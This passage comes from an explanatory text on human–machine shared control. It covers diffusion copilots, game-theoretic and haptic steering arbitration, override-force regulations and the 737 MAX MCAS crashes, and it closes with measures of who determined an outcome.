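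To preserve the person's intention, the copilot starts from the person's command. It first adds noise to u,

noisy command = √s · u + √(1 − s) · noise

and then removes noise for the same number of steps, which moves the result toward the recorded behaviour. The number s falls from about 1 toward 0 as the steps go on, and the designer chooses γ, the fraction of the steps to run. At s = 0.81, the noisy command still contains 0.9 of u. At s = 0.01 it contains only 0.1 of u, almost drowned in noise, and the network can recover little of what the person wanted.

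Raising γ makes the movements conform more to the recordings and less to the person's commands. In a simulated task with one goal on the left and one on the right, a moderate γ turned a user's clumsy commands into movements that usually reached the intended goal on the left. With γ close to 1, the paths were smooth, but about half of them ended at the wrong goal. Yoneda and colleagues also cite a mathematical bound on how far the result can stray from the person's command, and this bound loosens as the noise increases. The proof covers a different type of diffusion model from theirs, so it supports the intuition that more noise allows larger deviations but guarantees nothing for their system.

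They tested simulated pilots on Lunar Lander with γ at 0.4. Crashes in the table include flying out of bounds.

| Simulated pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 20.7% | 68.0% | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| Slow to change its actions | 21.3% | 75.0% | 76.7% | 9.7% |
| Gives no input | 0% | 27.0% | 100% | 19.0% |
| Expert | 77.7% | 78.7% | 12.3% | 8.0% |

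When the pilot gives no input, the copilot has no information about the landing site and succeeds in 27% of attempts. With the other pilots it succeeds in 68% or 75%, so the improvement comes from information in their faulty commands.

In the test with 17 people, the copilot raised success on Lunar Lander from 1.8% when they flew alone to 32.4%, and cut crashes from 98.2% to 61.2%. But the assisted people succeeded only slightly more often than the simulated pilot that did nothing, and they crashed about three times as often. This comparison is rough because the settings may have differed. In a second game, where the craft had to reach a point in the air, the copilot raised success from 17% to 35%. The pilot that did nothing succeeded 20% of the time, so the people's commands seem to have contributed more in this game.

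People used a real robotic arm to place a disc on one of two posts. The copilot raised their success rate from 89% to 100% and shortened their attempts by about a third.

The diffusion copilot adds a little fresh noise at every cleaning step, and *FlashBack* (2025) warns that this can push the action toward behaviour the person did not intend. *FlashBack* instead uses a consistency model, a network that can turn a noisy command into a clean one in very few steps. The copilots of Reddy and colleagues and Yoneda and colleagues also needed separate training for each task. By 2026, Zhou and colleagues could steer a general pretrained robot model without retraining it, although their method again uses explicit weights.

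### Two players with costs

The hindsight method leaves out how people respond to help. For example, a driver who feels the car steering itself may relax their grip, and the car then has to do more. Game theory can describe this mutual adjustment by giving each party a cost function and finding where their choices settle.

Suppose a person and a machine push a load toward a target one unit away, and the load moves by u + a. Both want it to reach the target, and effort is costly, so both try to minimise

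(1 − u − a)² + R_h · u² + R_r · a²

where R_h is the price of human effort and R_r is the price of robot effort. For a given a, the person does best with u = (1 − a)/(1 + R_h). For a given u, the machine does best with a = (1 − u)/(1 + R_r). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither party can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice. With R_h = 2 and R_r = 1, the equilibrium is u = 0.2 and a = 0.4. The ratio of u to a equals R_r/R_h, so the machine does twice as much because its effort is half as expensive.

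The person and the machine can also have different goals. Suppose the person wants the load at 1, the machine's target is 0, and the penalty on effort has a weight of 1 for both. At equilibrium, the person pushes with 0.67, the machine pulls back with 0.33, and the load ends up at 0.33. If the penalty on the machine's effort drops to a tenth of that, the person pushes harder, with 0.92, but has less influence on the result, because the load ends up at only 0.08.

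*Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) describes several driving systems built on such games. In one, the driver is the leader and the automation is the follower, which supports whatever path the driver intends. In another, the two reach a Nash equilibrium, and the division of authority shifts with the risk around the car. The paper's own controller does not use a game, but it also penalizes the automation's effort. It adds its own speed command to the driver's and keeps that addition small. In simulations based on recorded traffic, this reduced the automation's effort but made stability and efficiency moderately worse.

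A Nash equilibrium assumes that each party correctly predicts how the other will act. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, drop this assumption and model people who reason only a few steps ahead. At the lowest level, the person ignores the machine. In the first load example, that person pushes with 0.33, and the machine's best response is also 0.33. A person one level up expects that response and pushes with 0.22. At higher levels, the pushes approach the equilibrium of 0.2 for the person and 0.4 for the machine.

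Ascencio Trejo and colleagues compute five such levels of human behaviour in advance. While the system runs, the robot compares the actual movement with each level's prediction and converts the errors into a probability for each level. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all five levels. The hindsight method averages over goals in a similar way, but here the goal is known and the person's behaviour is uncertain.

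This rule was compared with two simpler ones on a simulated benchmark system. One responds only to the most probable level, and the other averages the stored responses to all the levels. The effort figures use the weights in the cost function.

| Robot's rule | Total cost | Robot effort | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost over all levels | 112.4 | 25.8 | 67.6 |
| Response to the most probable level | 187.6 | 182.0 | 64.9 |
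| Average of stored responses | 155.1 | 122.0 | 62.5 |

The person's share of the total effort is 72% under the new rule and 26% under the response to the most probable level, but the person works only 4% harder under the new rule. The share rises mainly because the robot does much less, so it is not a good measure of what the person contributed.

The evidence for the method is still limited. These tests used only simulated humans built from the same five levels the robot considers, and a real person might not behave like any of them. In a second simulation, with a two-joint arm, the robot ranked the right level first in all three cases but still gave it too low a probability after a minute.

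### Uncertainty as the weight

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, built a controller that combines goal inference with a cost function. From the operator's gaze and joystick movements, the robot estimates a probability b for each of six items in a bin. It summarises its uncertainty as an entropy H, scaled so that H is 1 when all six are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. It then plans a short way ahead to minimise

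H · (distance from the commanded position)² + (1 − H) · Σ b · (distance from the item)²

within limits on speed and on closeness to obstacles. The full cost also has a term for orientation, but the experiment used position alone.

Leaving the limits aside, this formula again gives a weighted average. The lowest-cost position is H times the commanded position plus 1 − H times the probability-weighted average of the items' positions, so the arbitration weight α is 1 − H. The averaging failure can also recur. If the robot has ruled out four items and finds the other two equally likely, H is about 0.39, so the machine has 61% of the weight and pulls toward a point midway between the two.

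Twenty people picked three items from a crowded bin in a set order, twice with the controller and twice with each of two alternatives. The first alternative leaves the operator in full control until the hand is close to the target, then takes over. The second continuously helps the operator toward all the items, weighted by distance.

| Measure (averages) | Intent-informed | Takes over near the target | Weighted by distance |
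|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.40 s | 11.22 s | 24.70 s |
| Length of path | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Joystick input | 19.70 | 49.76 | 108.12 |
| "I felt I was in control" (1–7) | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

The controller that takes over near the target was given the target in advance. The intent-informed controller had to infer it but was still much faster because it started helping earlier. The distance-weighted controller sometimes pulled toward the wrong item in the crowded bin. Genua and colleagues had to choose its settings because the original description gave none, so its poor result is weaker evidence.

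On a scale from 0 to 1, the machine's average level of autonomy was 0.68 with the intent-informed controller and 0.23 with the one that takes over near the target, but people felt about equally in control with both. In the feeding study, people had always felt less in control when they got more assistance. The results may differ because the intent-informed controller usually did what people wanted. They rated its understanding of their intentions at 6.35 out of 7. The study did not test the intent-informed controller without eye tracking, so it can't show how much of the gain came from gaze and how much from the use of entropy.

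### What the designer sets instead of α

In most of these systems, the designer still has one number to adjust, but it no longer multiplies the two commands.

| Setting | Person's command passes unchanged | Machine follows its own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance τ | At 1 | At 0 |
| Noise level γ | At 0 | At 1 |
| Cost ratio R_r/R_h | When very large | When close to 0 |

The hindsight method has no such parameter. The designer sets the cost function and the robot's speed relative to a full push on the stick.

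Between the extremes, the same setting can give the person different amounts of authority from one moment to the next, because the rule measures every action against the worst one available. One terrible option lowers the threshold and can give the person more freedom among the others. In the tolerance example, with τ = 0.3, the person's command was worth 5 and fell short of the threshold of 7. If an action worth −90 were also available, the threshold would drop to −20 and the person's command, still worth 5, would pass.

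The same noise level γ hides a small difference between two commands more easily than a large one. Yoneda and colleagues reported their main results with γ at 0.4 for the two spacecraft games but 0.2 for a task in which a robot arm pushed a block.

The ratio of the penalties on each party's effort translates directly into a division of effort only when both parties act in the same way and in the same units. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues simulated a two-joint arm in which the person pushes on the tip and the robot turns the joints. They set the penalty on effort at 30 for the person and 150 for the robot, but the person's penalty applies to a force and the robot's to a torque, so the ratio does not mean that the person does five times as much.

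## Sharing a control through force

In the systems described so far, the person and the machine each produce a command, and software combines the two. In haptic shared control ("haptic" refers to touch and force), both push on the same physical control instead. For example, a motor can turn the steering wheel while the driver holds it. The wheel's position then depends on both forces, and that position is the command that the car executes.

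Abbink and colleagues suggest that Rosenberg's virtual fixtures may have been the first case of sharing a control through force. The stiffest fixtures acted as walls that the operator could not push through. Later designers made the fixture move. In a car, a motor acts like a spring, pulling the steering wheel toward a target angle that the software recalculates as the road bends.

Abbink and colleagues propose four guidelines for people who work with automation. The human operator should:

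1. always remain in control, but be able to feel or start gradual shifts in how much the machine does;
2. get continuous feedback about what the automation does and where its limits lie;
3. interact with the automation all the time;
4. perform better, work less hard, or both.

They argue that force can satisfy all four. The driver remains in control as long as the motor cannot push harder than a person can. The torque on the wheel shows at every moment which way the machine would steer and how far the driver is from the machine's target. The driver responds through the same wheel by relaxing and letting it turn, tensing their arms against it, or actively turning with it. Part of this response is reflex, so it can be faster than a deliberate decision. Whether drivers also perform better has to be tested in experiments.

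### Two springs on one wheel

The designer has to choose how stiffly the machine holds the wheel to its target angle, which Abbink and colleagues call the level of haptic authority. At zero stiffness, the driver steers alone. If the stiffness is so high that no driver can turn the wheel away from the target, the system is in effect an autopilot. The level of haptic authority applies to a single control, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation can apply to a whole power plant.

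A driver's arms also behave roughly like a spring, with a target angle and a stiffness. Suppose the driver pulls toward 10° with a stiffness of 0.3 Nm per degree, and the machine pulls toward 0° with 0.2 Nm per degree. The wheel comes to rest where the two torques cancel:

0.3 × (10 − θ) = 0.2 × (θ − 0)

This gives θ = 6°. It is the same result as in the blending formula, with the driver's 10° as u, the machine's 0° as a, and a machine weight of

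α = machine stiffness / (driver stiffness + machine stiffness) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

If the driver tenses up and pulls with 0.8 Nm per degree, the wheel moves to 8° and the machine's weight halves to 0.2. The driver does this without pressing a button or waiting for the software to infer anything, and can feel the machine's resistance throughout.

More control takes more effort. The conflict torque is the torque with which the two parties oppose each other. In the example, it is 1.2 Nm when the wheel rests at 6° and 1.6 Nm when it rests at 8°. Holding the wheel at exactly 10° takes 2 Nm, which the driver can apply by aiming past 10°, for instance at 16.7° with the original stiffness of 0.3.

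An observer who records only the angle and the torque can't work out the machine's weight. A wheel at 6° with a conflict torque of 1.2 Nm fits the driver in the example, but it also fits a more relaxed driver who aims at 18° with a stiffness of 0.1. The machine's weight would then be 0.67 instead of 0.4. To tell the two drivers apart, a researcher can jolt the wheel slightly and measure how far it turns. The example also leaves out friction and the tyres' tendency to straighten the wheel.

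Many designers also cap the motor's torque, which makes the machine's share depend on the size of the disagreement. With a cap of 0.8 Nm, the driver who pulls toward 10° with a stiffness of 0.3 gets the wheel to 7.3°, so the machine's share is 0.27. If the same driver pulls toward 20°, the wheel reaches 17.3° and the machine's share is 0.13. Without the cap, the share would be 0.4 in both cases.

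When a driver and an assistant both apply force to a steering wheel, the wheel still settles at an average of the angles they want. If one tries to pass a pole on the left and the other on the right, the car can hit it. But when they share the wheel this way, the driver feels the assistant's opposition as it builds up.

### Adding the machine's input after the wheel

Other designs add the machine's input somewhere between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Suppose the driver holds the steering wheel at 10° and the machine subtracts 4°. The car turns as if the wheel were at 6°, as with the two springs, and the machine's weight is again 0.4. But the driver's hands are at 10° and feel no resistance, and tensing the arms changes nothing. The driver has to notice from the car's path that it is turning too little, and then turn the wheel further.

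Abbink and colleagues call this mixed-input shared control. Some versions do produce a force on the control. In a haptic flight director from 2007, the automatic controller flew the aircraft as long as the pilot kept the stick centred. The controller's actions pushed the stick off centre, and the pilot had to resist them to let the controller work. The pilot added a command by moving the stick away from the centre. In this design, resisting the force means the pilot agrees with the machine, whereas on a shared steering wheel it means the driver disagrees.

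Abbink and colleagues expect pilots to find it hard to know when and how to disagree, because the stick does not show what commands the controller is sending to the aircraft. They also expect the aircraft's changing response to erode the pilot's sense of how it handles, which matters most when the automation fails. They note that nobody had studied such long-term effects.

### Better lane keeping, more collisions

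Griffiths and Gillespie (2005), in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, tested a motor that acted like a light spring on the steering wheel. In a driving simulator, 11 people had to follow the centreline of a winding road at a constant 15 mph with one hand on the wheel. The motor pulled the wheel toward an angle that would return the car to the centreline, with a stiffness of 1.2 Nm per radian (about 0.02 Nm per degree) and a maximum torque of 0.82 Nm.

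Each five-minute run had thirty obstacles on the centreline. The automation could not detect them, so the car would have hit every one unless the driver acted. Participants knew that avoiding the obstacles was entirely up to the driver.

Participants drove with and without the spring under three conditions. In the first, they only drove. In the second, the screen was blank except for one-second glimpses that they requested by pressing a key. In the third, they drove while identifying which of three loudspeakers had played a tone. Griffiths and Gillespie measured the distance from the centreline only between obstacles, so that swerves around them would not count as errors.

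| Condition | Typical distance from centreline, alone | With the spring | Obstacles hit out of 330, alone | With the spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 0.68 m | 0.47 m | 2 | 10 |
| One-second glimpses | 1.41 m | 0.83 m | 6 | 21 |
| Tone task | 0.82 m | 0.50 m | 12 | 15 |

The spring cut the deviation from the centreline by 30% to 41%. Participants also needed to look less, and in the glimpse condition they had the road in view 40% of the time with the spring and 57% without it. With the spring, they responded to the tones 18 milliseconds faster, but no more accurately.

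The increase in collisions was statistically significant in the first two conditions but not with the tone task. Griffiths and Gillespie point out that the test put the spring at a disadvantage, because the obstacles stood exactly where it was steering. They also write that the increase disappeared when participants had only glimpses of the road, but their figures show the largest increase in that condition, from 6 collisions to 21. The numbers are small, and drivers differed a good deal.

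The drivers could easily have overridden the torque of 0.82 Nm, which is far below what an arm can produce. Yet they hit more obstacles than they did when driving alone. A light override force ensures that a driver who acts can prevail, but the driver may still act too late.

### When either party misses something

In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) compared haptic shared control with two ways of trading control. Again, 11 people drove a simulator, this time at 10 metres per second, past ten obstacles on each run. The driver could not see two of the obstacles, and the automation could not detect two others. Each visible obstacle came into view about four seconds before the car reached it.

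With the shared wheel, both parties could steer throughout. Under "Autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel, and a second press returned control to the automation. Under "Active Safety", the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took over, holding the wheel more stiffly.

| Arrangement | Both could detect the obstacle | Hidden from the driver | Hidden from the automation | Total |
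|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wheel | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 |
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 |

A driver or an automation that worked alone hit every obstacle hidden from it and no others. Each of the three arrangements prevented most of these collisions. But all three also led to a few collisions with obstacles that both parties could detect, which either would have avoided alone.

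Active Safety did much worse than the other two when the driver couldn't see the obstacle. In successful cases, the car left the centreline 9.0 metres before the hidden obstacle with Active Safety, compared with 11.9 metres with the shared wheel. Bhardwaj and colleagues interpret late swerves as a sign that the driver was not ready to give up control. A wheel that suddenly turns by itself may well seem faulty to a driver who sees an empty road.

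The shared wheel had the fewest collisions overall, but its lead over Autopilot could be due to chance. It had a small advantage in how drivers got around the obstacles. They started to swerve earlier and strayed less far from the centreline, although both differences only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047 and p = 0.049).

The motor's torque in this study had one part proportional to the gap between the actual and the target angle, as in a simple spring, and another part that grew for as long as the gap lasted. With the settings for the shared wheel, the torque from a constant gap doubles after half a second and reaches five times its initial value after two seconds, within the motor's limits. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose settings that let drivers easily override the motor. Still, the division of control in such a system depends on how long a disagreement lasts as well as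 on how stiff each party is.

### Changing the stiffness on the road

A stiff spring keeps the car closer to the machine's path, but it is harder for the driver to overcome when the machine is wrong. Griffiths and Gillespie describe this as a conflict between two goals, and according to Abbink and colleagues, most designers have settled it by trial and error. The alternative is to vary the stiffness while the car is moving.

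One proposal for aircraft borrows from horse riding, where the rider loosens the reins to let the horse choose most of the path and tightens them to take over. The flight system has a stiff mode and a light mode, and the pilot switches it from stiff to light with a sustained firm push. In a car, the machine can vary the stiffness according to danger. Abbink and colleagues built an accelerator pedal that became stiffer as the car got closer to the one in front. If a pedal is too stiff to push down, nobody can accelerate, whereas a very stiff steering wheel steers the car for the driver.

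Zwaan (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, based the wheel's stiffness on the time left before the car would cross a lane marking. With more than two seconds left, the wheel had its ordinary stiffness of 0.0085 Nm per degree. As the time ran down, the stiffness rose smoothly to three times that value, 0.0255, and it stayed there once the car had left the lane. Most of the increase came in the last second, since the formula gives only about 0.0135 with one second left. Zwaan stopped the increase at the lane edge so that a driver with a reason to leave the lane could still do so.

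One version stiffened the wheel in both directions. The other stiffened it only toward the nearer lane edge, so that steering back to safety stayed easy. Fourteen people tried both versions, along with a constantly light wheel, a constantly stiff wheel and manual driving. They drove at 24 metres per second on a simulated road whose lanes were alternately 3.6 and 2.2 metres wide. In all four assisted conditions, the motor also supplied 80% of the torque needed to follow a reference path.

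On straight roads and in wide curves, average conflict torque was lower when the wheel's stiffness varied than when it was constantly stiff. In wide curves, drivers were in conflict with the stiff wheel 30% of the time, compared with 11% for the others. *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, a later paper on this work, concludes in its abstract that varying the stiffness reduces conflict while keeping the safety benefits of a stiff wheel.

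The results support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. All four assisted conditions gave drivers more time in their riskiest moments than manual driving did, but a stiff wheel was no safer in this respect than a light one. The four differed only in narrow curves, where the wheel that stiffened in both directions did better than the light wheel. The experiment therefore found little safety benefit from stiffness for the varying wheel to preserve. The varying wheel was also light most of the time. Even on narrow straights, the two-directional version's stiffness averaged 0.0117, about a fifth of the way from the lower limit to the upper. In wide lanes it barely rose above the minimum.

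The evidence on workload is mixed too. Drivers used less torque with the varying wheel than with the stiff one, and on narrow roads they reversed the wheel less often than with the light one. Zwaan concludes that workload fell, but the drivers' own ratings did not differ among the four kinds of assistance.

Conflict torque needs careful interpretation. Zwaan counted conflict whenever the driver and the motor applied torque in opposite directions. This happened 68% of the time on straight roads, because the machine aimed for the exact middle of the lane and drivers did not. Much of that conflict was probably trivial. In curves, the machine's reference path cut the corner more sharply than most drivers wanted to. Lower stiffness makes such a disagreement less tiring, but only a different reference path would remove it.

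Abbink and colleagues also describe a system that softens the wheel in an emergency. When an obstacle appears straight ahead, the system lowers the wheel's stiffness around the angle that leads into the obstacle. In the most urgent cases the stiffness becomes negative, so the motor pushes the wheel further from straight ahead once it moves off centre. Suppose the machine's stiffness is −0.2 Nm per degree. A driver who holds the wheel straight with a stiffness of 0.3 Nm per degree can keep it there. With a stiffness of only 0.1, the driver cannot, and any small movement to one side grows. The driver chooses the side, and the machine then helps to complete the turn. In a simulator, this reduced crashes and steering effort compared with manual driving, and drivers responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner. It also deals with the pole problem, because the machine never chooses which way to turn.

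### How much force an override may take

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which covers steering equipment, requires that the driver be able to override any steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. A UN amendment sets a 50-newton limit on the force needed to override emergency steering, in which the car steers itself to avoid a collision.

The same limit applies to newer systems that steer and control speed together while the driver supervises. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires that a steering input by the driver override the steering assistance and take no more than 50 newtons of effort. The system may stay active during the override as long as the driver's input has priority.

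The 50-newton limit is about the weight of five kilograms, and at the rim of a wheel 38 cm across it produces a torque of 9.5 Nm. In the two-spring example, holding the wheel at 10° against the machine takes 2 Nm, or about 11 newtons at that rim. A torque of 9.5 Nm is more than eleven times the most that Griffiths and Gillespie's motor could apply, so the limit allows a machine with far more authority than the one in their experiment.

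OICA, the international association of carmakers, and CLEPA, the suppliers' association, reported a bench test in which all participants agreed that they could easily handle a force of 50 newtons. This is good evidence that people can produce the force when they are ready to, but it does not show how soon they would do so on the road when the car steers the wrong way.

Regulation 171 deals with timing separately. It requires manufacturers to design the system so that the driver can still control what it does, allowing for reaction time, and suggests limits on steering output as one way to do this. The system must also check that the driver is paying attention. Above 10 km/h, once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for five seconds, the system must ask the driver to hold it. The system can wait up to ten seconds if it can confirm that the driver is looking at the road.

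An April 2026 proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, would let systems withhold that request on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. Drivers with their hands off the wheel would lose the feedback that haptic shared control relies on. They would have to see a steering error and take hold of the wheel before they could counter the error.

### The 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override its automatic trim, but two crews lost control of their aircraft to it. The trim software, MCAS, moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that balances the aircraft between nose up and nose down. It operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time.

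According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) on Lion Air flight 610, a single MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5° at low speed, a limit Boeing had raised from 0.6° during development. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with trim switches on the control column. But if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS activated again five seconds after they released the switches, with no limit on the total movement over repeated activations.

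On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft gave readings about 21° too high. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times and kept the aircraft flying. He then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to undo each new movement of the stabiliser. The stabiliser moved further toward nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

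The preliminary report of Ethiopia's Accident Investigation Bureau (2019) on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 gives the stabiliser's position at each step. On its scale, one unit is one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose down.

| Event | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|
| Before MCAS activated | 4.6 |
| After the first activation | 2.1 |
| After the pilots trimmed back | 2.4 |
| After the second activation | 0.4 |
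| After the pilots trimmed back again | 2.3 |

The pilots then used the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor, so the next MCAS command had no effect. But the stabiliser was still 2.3 units from where it had started, and the pilots had to move it with a hand-turned wheel. The first officer tried and said it was not working. At the aircraft's high speed, the air pressed so hard on the tail that the wheel was very difficult to turn. About two and a half minutes later, the crew apparently switched the electric trim back on. They made two brief nose-up inputs, and five seconds after the second, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0 units. The aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board.

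The pilots' column moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, while MCAS moved the stabiliser itself, so the pilots and MCAS did not share a control as a driver and a motorised steering wheel do. The pilots felt the column become heavier but could not tell from the force which system was responsible. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that response while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work when the pilot was pulling back. The trim wheels beside the pilots' seats turned visibly, but the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and several other alerts. The manuals for Lion Air's pilots did not mention MCAS.

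When two parties act on a wheel like springs, the force between them disappears once they agree again, and their earlier disagreement has no lasting effect on the wheel. But the stabiliser stayed wherever MCAS had left it, so a pilot who undid only part of each movement started the next activation in a worse position, even though each activation stayed within its limit.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests of the failure left out the other alerts that a broken sensor would cause.

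The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault, used the cutout switches and completed the flight with manual trim. So the override could work if a crew identified the problem while the hand wheel was still usable. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but this also disconnected the motor they needed to bring the stabiliser back.

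## Measuring who determined what happened

On Lion Air flight 610, the pilots and MCAS both moved the stabiliser many times. Counting their inputs would not show which of them determined where the stabiliser ended up. That is a question about exercised influence, which researchers have studied by measuring how much input each party gave, calculating how well the machine's output predicts the outcome, and replacing one party's input to see whether the outcome changes.

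### Shares of input

The simplest measure is time. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for wheeled robots that travel on pavements, for example to deliver food. The robot normally drives itself toward GPS waypoints. When it can't handle a situation, a remote operator can type an instruction, draw a path on the camera image, or give an arrow for speed and direction. This input replaces the waypoint, but the robot still does the driving.

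Ma and colleagues report the Human Operation Ratio, the percentage of time under human control. Computing it requires only a log of when the human was in control. On 16 real routes totaling about 2.8 km, the ratio was 1.73% with AURA and between 9.74% and 16.9% with three other systems.

Ma and colleagues use the ratio to measure human effort. It suits that purpose but is a poor guide to influence. An operator who types "take the right side" may determine the next fifty metres of the route in two seconds. With a joystick, the same decision could take a minute of steering. The ratio would be much lower for the typed instruction, although the operator determined the same route both times.

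The ratio also depends on a convention about when human control ends. In tests on recorded video, Ma and colleagues assumed that each takeover lasts two seconds. Assuming four could have nearly doubled the ratio, even if everyone had behaved the same way. The ratio can be low even when interventions are frequent. The trial on real pavements recorded 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres with AURA, about one every six metres, although human control took up only 1.73% of the time.

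When two parties hold the same object, an observer can compare forces instead. Force dominance is one party's force along the direction of motion divided by the net force in that direction. If two people slide a table, and one pushes with 6 newtons and the other with 2, the first has a dominance of 75%. If the second person pulls back with 2 newtons, the net force is 4 newtons and the first person's dominance is 150%, which can't be read as a share. The measure needs a separate force sensor for each party, because a single sensor on the table records only the combined force.

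Force dominance fails as a measure of influence when nothing moves, because a driver and a motor that hold a steering wheel at rest always push equally hard in opposite directions. In the two-spring example, the driver gained influence by tensing up, but the two forces were equal before and after.

A third measure is the angle between the person's command and the command the system executes. Calculating it requires a record of both commands at each moment. An angle of zero means the system moved in exactly the direction the person asked for. Bowman and Zhang used a measure of this kind to evaluate their separate weights.

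However, a person's command can agree with a robot's action without influencing it. If a robot always goes to the left cup and the person also pushes left, the angle is zero, but the push makes no difference. A person can also influence the outcome when the action differs from the command. When Reddy and colleagues' copilot used commands only as clues to the landing site, it could fly in directions the pilot had not commanded and still land where the pilot wanted. The angle is also undefined whenever the person gives no command.

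An observer can compute all of these figures from a single run without knowing the person's goal. They describe what went into the system, but like the arbitration weight α, which the designer sets, they don't measure what resulted.

### What the machine's output leaves unexplained

A different approach starts from the outcome. If someone who knows everything the machine put out can still not predict what happens, something else must have determined the rest. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, attribute that remainder to the person. Their causal responsibility score is

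H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the outcome and Y stands for the machine's outputs. H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome, which measures in bits how uncertain it is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has none. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains on average once one knows Y. The score runs from 0, where the machine's outputs fully predict the outcome, to 1, where they are no help at all.

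Suppose a machine recommends approving or rejecting loan applications, and a clerk makes the final decision. The machine recommends "yes" in half of the cases, and the clerk follows it 90% of the time, whichever way it goes. Out of 100 cases, the counts are:

| | Clerk approves | Clerk rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Machine recommends yes | 45 | 5 |
| Machine recommends no | 5 | 45 |

The clerk approves half of the applications, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the uncertainty that remains is that of an event with a probability of 90%:

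H(Z|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

The score is therefore 0.47 for somebody who departs from the recommendation in one case out of ten. It is this high because a few unpredictable departures add a lot of uncertainty. At 99% agreement, the score is 0.08.

Since the clerk's decision, X, is also the outcome here, the score can equally be written H(X|Y)/H(X). The numerator is easy to get from the counts, because

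H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

where H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the four cells in the table. That gives 1.47 − 1 = 0.47 again. Douer and Meyer's first paper has this formula right, but their later paper on laboratory experiments misprints it with H(X) subtracted instead of H(Y). In the loan example the slip does no harm, because H(X) and H(Y) are both 1. In general, it would give the uncertainty about the machine's recommendation for someone who already knows the clerk's decision.

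Douer and Meyer's score measures what the person adds beyond the machine's output, and everything the two have in common counts toward the machine's share. The other 0.53 is therefore not a measure of what the machine adds in the same sense. To score the machine by the same formula, we ask how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once we know the clerk's decision. None remains, so the machine scores 0.

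To calculate the score, an observer needs enough cases to estimate how often each combination of machine output and outcome occurs. One case isn't enough, because a single outcome has no entropy. The method also assumes that the pattern stays the same over time. Suppose a clerk ignores the machine for the first fifty cases, so that his decisions are statistically independent of its advice, and then follows it every time for the next fifty. The score is 1 for the first fifty cases, 0 for the next fifty, and 0.81 for all hundred together. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the score repeatedly while people are still learning, to see whether it stops changing.

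They apply the formula to a simplified autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a human operator who always makes the final decision. They assume that the operator weighs both sources of information perfectly and agrees with the designers about how serious each error is. Even so, the operator's score drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator to the difference between targets and other objects. In the terms used here, the operator then has full authority but little influence. The score is the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator stops it, because the formula doesn't account for time or for whether the operator must approve or veto.

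### A coin flipper and an expert

If the clerk flips a coin for each application, the recommendation no longer helps to predict the decision, so the clerk scores 1, the highest possible score. This is right in the narrow sense that the clerk's coin determined every outcome, but the clerk's judgement played no part. The score doesn't distinguish judgement from noise, or the clerk's noise from noise that arises elsewhere. Douer and Meyer assume that no noise arises inside the combined system. If a clerk always followed the machine and a faulty database then reversed one decision in ten at random, the clerk would score 0.47.

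Next, suppose the clerk is an expert who studies every file without looking at the recommendation and always reaches the correct decision. If the machine is always correct too, its recommendations predict the clerk's decisions perfectly, and the clerk scores 0. A colleague who follows every recommendation also scores 0, and so does one who always does the opposite. The formula measures how well the recommendations predict the decisions, whatever the reason.

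Real people and machines make mistakes, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose both are right 87% of the time, 40% of cases call for a "yes", and the person ignores the machine completely. The person still scores just under 80%, because the two often agree when both are right.

### Predicted, measured and felt

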